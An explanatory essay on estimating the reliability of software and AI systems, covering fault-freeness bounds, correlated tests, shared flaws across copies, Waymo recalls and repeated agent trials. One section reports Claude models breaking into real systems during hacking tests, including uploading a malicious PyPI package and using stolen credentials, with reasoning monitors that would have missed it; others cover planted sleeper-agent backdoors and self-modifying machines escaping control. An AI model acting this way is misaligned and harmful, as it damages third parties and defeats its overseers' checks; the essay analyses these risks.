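A program that starts with ten faults should, after 1,000 hours of use and repair, have an expected failure rate of at most 0.0037 per hour, or about one failure every 270 hours. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of how many faults there were at the start, but not of how often each fault causes failures.

The bound limits an average failure rate, and a program's true rate can differ from that average. If a program starts with one fault at the worst rate, there is a 37% chance that the fault is still there after t hours, which makes the true rate 1/t, and a 63% chance that it has gone, which makes the true rate zero.

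If the program might have had no faults at the start, N can be below one. With a 10% chance of a single fault, the probability of surviving another period as long as the first is at least 97.5%, and it stays at or above 90% however long the period. Strigini and Povyakalo's figure for the same prior is 97.4% rather than 97.5%, because they assume that the first period was free of failures, whereas Bishop and Bloomfield allow for a fault that appears during it and gets fixed.

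Even with this bound, showing that a failure rate is very low takes an impractical amount of use. Lowering the bound for a single fault to one failure per billion hours would take about 370 million hours of use, or 42,000 years.

Data from real software show a similar pattern of diminishing returns. Littlewood describes a command and control system whose testers had found and corrected 40 failures after 6,380 seconds of running time, when its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After almost twelve times as much testing (74,364 seconds and 130 failures), the average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds. He also cites records from nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. Faults like these are the main reason a clean record can't show that a large program is free of faults,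 although each one does little harm over a short period.

The bound assumes that users notice every failure and that developers fix the fault immediately. If it takes d failures to get a fault fixed, the bound is d times as high. The bound also assumes that a repair does not introduce a new fault or make an old one worse. Littlewood considers this unsafe for critical systems, because there is no limit to the damage a bad repair could do. He recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free record since the last repair.

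### Evidence that a system has no faults

If testing can't establish that a program has no faults, the probability that it has none must come partly from other sources, such as proof. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability above 90% can be plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked exhaustively, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It can also be plausible if the claim covers only one kind of failure and there is a formal proof that the program can't fail in that way.

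A proof still leaves some doubt because, as Littlewood points out, it may contain an error, or the formal specification may not capture what users need. In the second case, the program could meet its specification and still cause an accident. To estimate the probability that a proven program still has a fault, an assessor would need to know how often similar proofs have missed faults.

The quality of the development process is another possible source. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating how many faults the developers probably introduced and what share of them the checks usually catch. Littlewood cautions that there is little data on the reliability of software from any given process, and that such data would describe an average product, while the one under assessment could be much worse.

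The developer's earlier products also provide evidence. If a company has made ten similar products and none had a fault, someone who started with no idea of its success rate should give the next product an 11/12, or 92%, chance of being fault-free. This figure combines two quantities that Zhao (2016) treats separately in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*: the share of a population that is fault-free and an assessor's confidence that one particular program is fault-free.

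Nobody can know that the ten earlier products were fault-free, because some may have faults that no one has yet triggered. This is one of Strigini and Povyakalo's reasons for settling for quasi-fault-freeness. Long, trouble-free use of a product can justify confidence that its failure rate is extremely low, even if not zero. Enough such products can then justify assigning a probability to the next one's rate being equally low. The worst-case calculation uses this tiny rate instead of zero.

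The substitution barely weakens the guarantee over short periods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's failure rate is at most one in a million steps, and the system has completed 1,000 steps without a failure. The guaranteed chance of no failure in the next 1,000 steps is 97.3%, compared with 97.4% for true fault-freeness. Over the next million steps, it falls to about 33%, compared with 90% for true fault-freeness. The objection therefore rules out a guarantee for unlimited time but not one for a realistic period, provided the earlier products have run long enough to support such a low rate.

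Even a modest probability that a backup has no faults can be useful. Littlewood gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a much simpler hard-wired system backs up a primary safety system with 100,000 lines of code. Suppose the primary fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed whenever the primary did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be only one in a million. Multiplying these two figures is more defensible than multiplying the failure rates of two similar pumps, because it doesn't assume that two faulty systems fail independently. It still assumes that whether the backup has a fault is unrelated to which demands are difficult for the primary. Zhao and colleagues add that an assessor is also uncertain about both figures, and allowing for this weakens the claim.

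### Clean records from unreliable systems

A system can also have a clean record because the testing was poor. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the monitor on the batch machine is broken and would never report a failure. Fifty clean steps then lower the probability of a defect to 0.17% instead of 0.06%. Further clean steps cannot bring it below 0.11%, because a defective machine with a broken monitor would always appear clean.

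Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a more general version of this problem. In their model, each test has the same overall chance of failure, but the result of one test can change the chance that the next one fails. The assessor assigns some probability to positive correlation, in which successes tend to follow successes, and the calculation again uses the worst case.

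If the assessor is certain that tests are independent, a growing clean record brings her closer to certainty that the failure rate is below the target. But if she gives any probability to positive correlation, her guaranteed confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. In the most extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system whose failure rate is slightly above a target of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. A system with independent failures would eventually fail, even with a tiny failure rate, so a long enough clean record favours the correlated system.

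Whether this matters depends on the cause of the correlation. If the correlation continued in service, a system that had passed its first test would never fail. The danger comes from causes that exist only during testing. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and failures that go undetected. They also suggest examining whether the chance of future failure-free operation is a more robust measure than the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for that chance, but its model assumes that failures are independent.

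The fall in confidence disappears if the system might be fault-free. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also from 2022, Salako and Zhao show that confidence then levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ),

where θ is the prior probability of fault-freeness, b is the target failure rate and φ is the probability of positive correlation. If θ is 70%, φ is 5% and b is very small, the limit is about 93%. To go further, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a check that the monitor detects deliberately introduced failures.

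### Applications to machine learning

Salako and Zhao assume that a self-driving car's risk of a fatal event is at least one in 10^15 per mile. They don't use a point mass at zero, because they don't expect software that relies on machine learning for such a complex task to be fault-free. The developers in their example aim for a risk of one in 10 billion per mile, a hundredth of the risk with human drivers. That goal is a form of quasi-fault-freeness. A car that met it would have at least a 90% chance of driving a billion miles without a fatal event.

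In this example, a record with a few isolated failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none. Isolated failures show that not every result repeats the first and that the monitoring detects at least some failures.

Developers can also build up a record gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits the risk early on and uses each period of safe driving to support the next stage. Suppose a developer starts with a 90% probability that the car's system has no faults and doubles the total distance driven at each stage. If there have been no failures so far, the next stage has at least a 97.4% chance of passing without one. The chance of completing ten stages without a failure is at least 90%. Multiplying the 97.4% figure over ten stages gives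 only 77%, because that calculation assumes a different worst-case fault at each stage, and no single system could have them all.

A language model's clean result on a test set can be weak evidence if the model attempts each question only once. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt from repeated attempts. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, it finds a 90% probability that at least one prompt gets a safe response less than 2% of the time. Repeated attempts can also separate persistent flaws from occasional lapses. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent failed four tasks in a single run, but it completed two of them in at least 10 of 15 attempts.

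### Conditions for relying on a clean record

A clean record is evidence about later use only if later use resembles the use that produced the record. Littlewood explains that a software fault always causes a failure in the same circumstances, but chance determines when those circumstances arise. Suppose the input that triggers a fault makes up one in a million test cases but one in 100 cases in service. A test of 10,000 cases would have a 99% chance of missing the fault, and the system would have an even chance of failing within its first 69 cases in service.

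The probability of fault-freeness carries over to new uses more easily than a failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that it doesn't depend on how often each kind of demand occurs, as long as the new use involves the same range of demands and requires the same responses. This applies to evidence from a proof, but the part of the probability that comes from a clean record is weaker for inputs that were rare in that record.

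The system must also stay the same, or the assessor needs a reason to believe that a change has not made it worse. Some recent work on self-driving cars relies on that assumption to reuse evidence after software changes. The assumption fails if an update introduces new faults. Someone must also be able to notice failures, because undetected ones do not appear in the record. A flaw whose trigger was absent from testing violates the requirement of similar use.

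## Flaws shared by copies, replaced by updates or waiting for a trigger

AI developers often replace a model within months, and they run many copies of it at once. Long-run survival depends on whether a 5% chance of a flaw applies once to everything they build, once to each version, or separately each time someone starts a copy.

### What the flaw belongs to

Suppose a company releases 20 versions of a system, one after another, and runs each one 1,000 times. An analyst estimates a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, which is certain to cause a disaster while the system is in use. The flaw might affect a single run, if an unlucky random choice early on is enough to cause it. It might affect every run of one version, like a bug in its code. Or it might affect all 20 versions, if it comes from a training method they share.

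| The 5% chance applies to | Number of draws | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 20,000 | practically 0 |
| Each version | 20 | 36% |
| The shared training method | 1 | 95% |

The middle figure is 0.95^20. The risk may also be split between the training method and the individual versions. If the method has a 4% chance of causing a fatal flaw and each version adds a fresh 1%, the first version still carries a risk of about 5%. The chance of getting through 20 versions is then 0.96 × 0.99^20, or 79%, and the chance of getting through 200 is 13%. Even the most thorough testing of the first version can't reveal how the risk is split, but comparing several versions can, because a flaw in the method should turn up in most of them.

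Less severe flaws may stay hidden for longer than a version lasts, so an update can remove one before it does any harm. This doesn't help if the next version is just as likely to have a flaw of its own. Suppose each version has a probability π of a flaw that causes a failure with probability q per day. If m versions follow one another and each lasts T days, then

S = [1 − π + π(1 − q)^T]^m.

With π = 5% and q = 0.1%, the chance of getting through 10,000 days (about 27 years) depends on how often the developer starts afresh:

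| New version | Chance of no failure in 10,000 days |
|---|---|
| Never | 95.0% |
| Every 1,000 days | 72.5% |
| Every 100 days | 62.1% |
| Every day | 60.7% |

With a new version every day, this becomes the constant-hazard model, with a daily risk of 5% × 0.1%. Frequent updates therefore remove the main advantage of risk from a latent flaw, which is that a system without the flaw stays safe. Real updates can carry less risk than this if developers learn from earlier versions, or more if they test each release less because another will follow soon.

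### Copies that fail together

Now suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of one version, and each copy fails on 0.1% of days. If the copies fail independently, one fails per day on average, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If a shared flaw makes every copy fail at the same moment, the average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 copies fail together about once every 2.7 years, with no failures in between.

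The average loss is the same in both cases if every failure causes the same loss. But each failure often does more damage when many happen at once, because a thousand simultaneous failures leave no working copies to take over and nobody has enough staff to deal with them all. An insurer or regulator would care about the worst day as well as the average.

Partial dependence also makes the number of failures more variable. If the failures of any two of N copies on a given day have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures that day is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 11. The share of copies that fail then varies as much as it would among about 91 independent copies, and adding copies at the same correlation could not raise that number above 100.

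Running many copies also helps to find flaws, but only some kinds. Suppose a flaw in the shared software has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure in each copy each day, depending on the inputs that copy receives. A thousand copies have a 63% chance of revealing it on the first day, while one copy would take 1,000 days to reach the same chance. If the flaw depends on something that reaches every copy at once, such as a date, running a thousand copies for a day provides no more evidence than running one. An assessor who counts each copy's day as a separate step has to assume that each copy meets the conditions that trigger the flaw independently of the others.

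### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs shared driving software on thousands of cars, so its recall notices to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describe defects by software version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software released before 7 November 2024. It lists 1,212 vehicles, 100% of them with the defect.

A year later, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, in one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway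 hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, again reporting the defect in 100% of them, and every car capable of driverless operation had new software by 29 June.

Waymo resumed freeway trips for riders on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The failures recurred in the autumn, and a November recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists eight similar events between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area a few days later. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on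 freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

At least 15 of the 24 events in the two notices happened on three days, which is good evidence of a shared cause. Such clusters would be very unlikely if each car had faced its own small, independent risk. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure, and a single night's roadworks can lead several of them to such a closure.

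Shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo began the update on June 16 and finished it within two weeks, and it could take the whole fleet off the freeways at any time. Nobody could retrain a whole fleet of human drivers in two weeks, although those drivers would not all make the same mistake on the same night.

The autumn failures are harder to interpret. The June update may have left part of the original flaw in place, or later software may have introduced a new one. Freeway closures may also be so varied that any version would have difficulty with some of them, in which case the shared cause lies partly in the task. Still, the return of the same kind of failure after a repair is evidence against treating each version's risk as completely independent. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, according to *Waymo Issues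 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 30 November Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem and had stopped its cars from using freeways in the meantime.

None of this gives a failure rate. A defect share of 100% means that every recalled car had the flawed software, not that every car would drive into a construction zone. Calculating the rate would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which the notices don't give. The spring notice lists 13 events over 38 days, and the autumn notice lists 11 over 40 days. The risk per closure could still have fallen a great deal or not at all, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the July filing with NHTSA also mentions "other events" without counting them.

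Waymo could also recover from these failures. Rivers reports that none of the autumn events caused a collision or an injury. The number of cars that enter closed lanes is therefore a poor guide to how often such a flaw will kill someone, although a car driving at speed past road workers clearly could kill one of them.

Fixing one shared flaw also leaves others in place. In May 2026, between the Phoenix and Bay Area failures, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Even a perfect repair for construction zones would not fix that flaw.

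### Four break-ins by Claude models

The source of a language model's bad behaviour can be much harder to identify than a software version. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration in tests built by one outside partner.

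Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task.

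When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The change matters for forecasting because repairing the test environment fixes the flaws there but not those in the model, which are present wherever the model is used.

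The best evidence for the second view comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's output acknowledged this more often, but the model continued at about the same rate. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

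Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this kind of failure can happen without a misconfiguration. Anthropic still believes that the four incidents in its own assessment would not have happened if the partner's tests had been isolated as intended. That belief is consistent with the UK result, because the four incidents needed both a model with the wrong disposition and an open connection.

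Chance also affected the outcome of each run. When the researchers restarted the internal model from points in its transcript, it continued attacking in most of the new runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. A single run, good or bad, is weak evidence of what the same model would do next time.

The four incidents share causes at two levels, the test partner's environment and a tendency found in several models, but random variation also played a part. They can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and it found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when the researchers rebuilt the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

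The two figures are compatible because most of the 141,000 runs probably never put a model in the same situation. The first figure depends heavily on how often that situation arose, while the second applies only once it has. Neither figure measures the risk to a customer, because the models in these tests were instructed to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. The six runs are also not independent observations, since four of them were runs of Opus 4.7 on the same exercise, and all four attacked the same company.

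Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring about the number of past incidents, but dividing that number by 481 million would give an even less useful rate, because Anthropic deliberately included many kinds of run unrelated to hacking.

In the replication, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action in about 30% of runs instead of 80%. That is a large improvement for a single exposure, but a model with a 30% risk would still have only a 3% chance of doing no harm over ten independent exposures to the same situation. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

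Safeguards can share a flaw with the system they are meant to check. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The same biased reasoning would have made two layers fail at once. By contrast, the classifiers that screen requests to another model, Claude Fable 5, for hacking would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

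### Flaws that wait for a trigger

Testing before Mythos 5's release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A model can have an excellent record and still have a flaw that acts only under such a condition.

Suppose a system has such a flaw with probability π, and the flaw causes a failure the first time its condition arises. Then

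S(n) = 1 − π + π × P(condition not met by step n).

If the condition has an independent chance q of arising at each step, the last factor is (1 − q)^n and the formula is the earlier two-type model. Other conditions give very different curves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that will make it fail on day 1,000. Its probability of survival is 100% through day 999 and 90% from day 1,000 onward. The hazard is zero on every day except day 1,000, when it is 10%. A mixture of fixed failure rates can't produce this pattern, because its hazard never rises.

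A clean record before day 1,000 provides no evidence about whether this flaw is present, because a flawed system and a sound one would have behaved identically. After 999 days without a failure, the chance that the flaw is present is still 10%. If the condition instead had a 0.1% chance of arising each day, the same record would lower the probability to 3.9%.

An assessor usually doesn't know what the trigger would be. Suppose she thinks that a flaw, if there is one, is equally likely to have a trigger that comes up in 1% of tests or one that never comes up in them. A thousand clean tests practically rule out the first kind, and the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to 5.3%. More tests of the same sort can't lower it further, so she would have to create new conditions or find another way to inspect the system.

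The flaw may not act every time. If it causes a failure with probability r whenever its condition arises, the formula becomes

S(n) = 1 − π + π × E[(1 − r)^M],

where M is the number of times the condition arises in the first n steps and E means the average over possible values of M. The Claude replications estimate something like r for one particular condition. The distribution of M is usually the harder part, because it depends on how people will use the system and what they will connect it to.

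Researchers have also planted triggered flaws on purpose. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write code with security holes when a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and to behave normally otherwise. The safety training methods of the time often failed to remove the behaviour, and training against known bad examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The experiment showed that such a flaw could persist in a model that looked safe, but it did not measure how often one would arise by accident.

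A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could detect when one of these planted flaws was about to take effect, though they warned that naturally occurring flaws might be harder to detect. Nobody planted the biased reasoning described in the 2026 assessment. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for it, but found that adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it on a test kept separate from training. Training can evidently reduce some conditional flaws without removing them, since the newer models still misbehaved in the replication.

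The most troublesome triggers are differences between testing and real use. If a system misbehaves only when its actions have real consequences, a safe test may not produce the trigger, and a test realistic enough to produce it may do real damage. Developers can reduce the danger by expanding use in stages and limiting what the system can access, so that the trigger first occurs where a failure is survivable.

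### Systems that keep changing themselves

The most pessimistic view of updates concerns machines that make them without human help. The essay *Designing for perpetual control* describes a machine that can keep running on its own and keeps modifying itself in response to the world. From each state, it can change in many ways, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the resulting paths are safe. Given enough time, according to the essay, the machine will end up on an unsafe one. Engineers could build in mechanisms to correct harmful changes, but the machine's interactions with its surroundings would be too complex for these mechanisms to work forever.

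This is Yampolskiy's argument about repeated risk, with each revision as a step, and it explains why a sound first version might not be enough. In a quoted reply, a friend of the essay's author likewise says that people treat alignment as a task to complete once, when they would have to repeat it for every more advanced successor.

The argument is weakest where it infers the probability of unsafe paths from their number. Almost all possible changes to a page of text would spoil it, but a careful copyist makes very few of them. The risk depends on how likely the machine is to choose or undergo a harmful change, and how likely it is to correct one in time. The essay adopts Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion but derives no law of control comparable to the conservation of energy.

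The main reply is that later versions can inherit soundness from earlier ones. Suppose the first version has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw. Each later version either keeps everything relevant to safety unchanged or, with some probability, draws a fresh 5% risk:

| Chance that a revision draws a fresh risk | Survival over 20 versions | Survival over 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% | 58% |
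| 50% | 59% | 8% |
| 100% | 36% | 0.6% |

Inheritance helps a great deal over 20 versions, but any fixed chance of a new risk eventually brings the chance of survival toward zero. For it to level off above zero, the risk has to keep falling. If the first version's risk is 5% and each revision carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of revisions is about 90%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 5%/k for version k, the chance of survival does tend to zero, but so slowly that it is still about 49% after a million versions.

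The risk may fall, because a system with good aims would have a motive to preserve them in its successors, and a more capable system might be better at finding mistakes before they spread. A commenter on the essay notes that greater intelligence brings both greater risks and greater power to deal with them, and considers the balance very uncertain.

Defenders of the argument can answer that a motive to preserve good aims protects only against changes the system notices. According to the essay, the outside world can also alter a machine's parts, and what survives may depend on selection rather than on anyone's plan. Another open question in the essay is whether keeping the most important code stable would be enough if everything around it kept changing. A more advanced successor might also be harder to check, and if the system doing the checking has a hidden flaw, every later version could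 inherit it.

Existing systems give only weak evidence on this question. Biased reasoning generally declined across Anthropic's production models, but Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier that did worse on tests of this and related behaviours. Safety partly carried over between versions in that series, but not reliably enough for one version's record to guarantee the safety of the next. People also directed the training of these models and could withdraw a bad one. A machine that redesigned itself without human involvement could have a higher or lower risk per revision.

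Self-modification would also leave copies with less in common. If a thousand copies learn separately and each has an independent 0.1% risk of developing a fatal flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, but practically no chance that they all do. Separate risks are safer than a single shared 0.1% risk only if the sound copies, or the people running them, can stop a flawed one before it does irreversible harm.

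## Repeated attempts: do AI agents fail on the same tasks?

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task twenty times, each time from an identical copy of the starting environment, but they can't rerun a year for a dam or a century for a species. If the agent succeeds on only some attempts, the difference must come from chance within the attempts. Failure on all twenty is more likely due to a fixed mismatch between the agent and the task. If each attempt counts as a step, each task is like a separate unit in the batch machine, because it may have its own failure rate.

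### Succeeding every time and succeeding at least once

Suppose two agents each succeed on half of their attempts. One has a 50% chance of success on every task, and the other always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Running each task once isn't enough to distinguish them. If each task is run 20 times, the first agent has about a one in a million chance of succeeding every time on any given task, while the second succeeds every time on half of the tasks.

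*pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents handle users' requests under a company's rules. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the agent succeeds k times running with probability θ^k. For a whole benchmark,

pass^k = the average of θ^k over the tasks.

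This is the survival probability S(k) of a mixture model, with θ in place of 1 − p, so it levels off at the share of tasks on which the agent never fails.

A companion measure, *pass@k*, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which equals the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^k. It is the relevant measure when someone can easily check results and discard the failures, while pass^k is more relevant when every attempt has consequences. For the agent with a 50% chance on every task, pass^20 is almost zero and pass@20 is almost 100%. For the agent with fixed strengths and weaknesses, both are 50%.

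### Business tasks with twenty attempts each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts per task. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support desks at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical task, a customer wants to change a booking. The agent must ask for missing details, find the reservation, apply the company's policy and update the right records. Another language model plays the customer. Afterwards, a program compares the company's database with the correct final version, and the attempt fails if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary.

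Models with similar average success rates had very different patterns of failure:

| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks with 20 successes | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, the probability of it succeeding 20 times in a row on any one task would be about 0.002%. Li and colleagues would have had to run the entire benchmark about a hundred times to see one such task, but they saw 231 in a single run. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a perfect record on 68 tasks, and even that is too many for its chance of success to be the same on every task.

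GPT-6 Astra behaves almost like an agent with fixed strengths and weaknesses. It got the same result in all 20 attempts on three quarters of the tasks, and it succeeded about half the time on the remaining 129. Kimi-K3's results varied between attempts on four fifths of the tasks.

The 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never completed are mostly not impossible. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it must have completed at least 116 of those 147 at least once. The fixed failure therefore belongs to a pairing of agent and task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, accordingly define a task's difficulty relative to the agent that attempts it. (Both also worked on Thinkingbox.)

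Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a failure does. With 20 attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct result, Kimi-K3 would complete 94% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 71%. If a single mistaken refund does serious harm, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice, provided the operator knows which tasks it can do.

### What twenty successes establish

The counts of tasks solved in all 20 attempts are a better guide to pass^20 than the percentages Li and colleagues report. They estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes scores 0.95^20, or 0.36, where a perfect task scores 1. They chose this method because a task with fewer than 20 successes adds nothing to the plain count, which therefore hardly distinguishes between weak models. But the estimate is biased upward because θ^k is a convex function of θ, as Milletarì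 and Kundu explain. If the true success rate on a task is 90%, the true pass^20 is 12%, but the estimate averages 26%. For Kimi-K3, the method gives a pass^20 of 17.6%, compared with 13.4% from the count.

Succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task is weak evidence of how reliably an agent can do it. An agent that fails on 14% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so the record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Similarly, 20 failures don't prove that success is impossible.

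The 231 tasks together are much stronger evidence, and we can use the biased estimate to bound the hazard after 19 successes. GPT-6 Astra's estimated pass^20 of 46.89% is equivalent to 237.7 perfect tasks, 6.7 more than it actually had. Each task with exactly 19 successes contributes 0.36 to that excess, so there were at most 18 of them. The one failure on such a task was equally likely to come on any of the 20 attempts, so we should expect fewer than one task with 19 successes followed by a failure, compared with 231 with 20 successes. The hazard after 19 successes is therefore at most about 0.4%, down from 42% on the first attempt. For Kimi-K3, the same calculation gives at most about 4%, down from 43%. As in the batch machine, the hazard falls without any change in the agent.

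The simulated customer's wording varies between attempts, so some of the variation in these results comes from the conversation and not from the agent. Technical errors count as failures, which can make an agent look less reliable on a task than it is. But 477 of the 507 tasks are graded only on the database, so an agent that makes the right changes and then describes them incorrectly to the customer still passes.

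### How much of the variation lies between tasks

The variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt at a random task is m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. Milletarì and Kundu split it into two parts:

m(1 − m) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)].

Var(θ) measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and E[θ(1 − θ)] is the average chance variation within a task. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, Var(θ) / (m(1 − m)). It is also the correlation between any two attempts at the same task. It is 0 for an agent with the same success rate on every task and 1 for an agent that always gets the same result on a given task.

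Li and colleagues don't report an intraclass correlation, but it can be worked out roughly from their standard errors. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the benchmark's average score is

(Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/N) / M.

GPT-6 Astra's standard error is 2.03 percentage points. With M = 507 and N = 20, the two equations give a Var(θ) of about 0.207 out of a total variance of 0.243, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.85. Kimi-K3's intraclass correlation is about 0.48.

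GPT-6 Astra has about a 94% chance of succeeding on its second attempt at a random task if its first attempt succeeded, but only about a 9% chance if its first attempt failed. For Kimi-K3, the chances are 78% and 30%.

When an agent tends to fail on the same tasks, repeating those tasks gives less information about its average success rate than trying new ones. GPT-6 Astra's 10,140 attempts give about as much information about its average success rate on tasks of this kind as 590 attempts would if each were at a different task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates spread evenly between zero and one. Treating the 400 results as independent made the estimated average look about three times as precise as it was. More attempts at the same 20 tasks could not remove the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the tasks they had not tried.

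In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, using scores that allow partial credit. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.78.

Their pass rates support the same conclusion. The model attempted each of 87 tasks five times and passed 19.3% of attempts. If it had that chance on every task, it would have passed about 57 tasks at least once and almost none all five times. It actually passed 24 at least once and 12 all five times. Most of its failures were therefore predictable from the task, but it passed half of those 24 tasks only some of the time.

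The figure of 0.78 is not a fixed property of the model. When Sediqin and colleagues later reran 50 of the 87 tasks under the same configuration, 46% had unstable results, compared with 25% in the first campaign. Five attempts per task are evidently too few to settle which tasks are stable. The intraclass correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has an intraclass correlation of zero. If a benchmark's designers add an equal number of tasks that the agent can never do, the correlation rises to one third without any change in the agent.

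Newer models' results still vary between attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of 66 tasks on its first recorded run. It failed at least one of the five runs on 21 of those 43.

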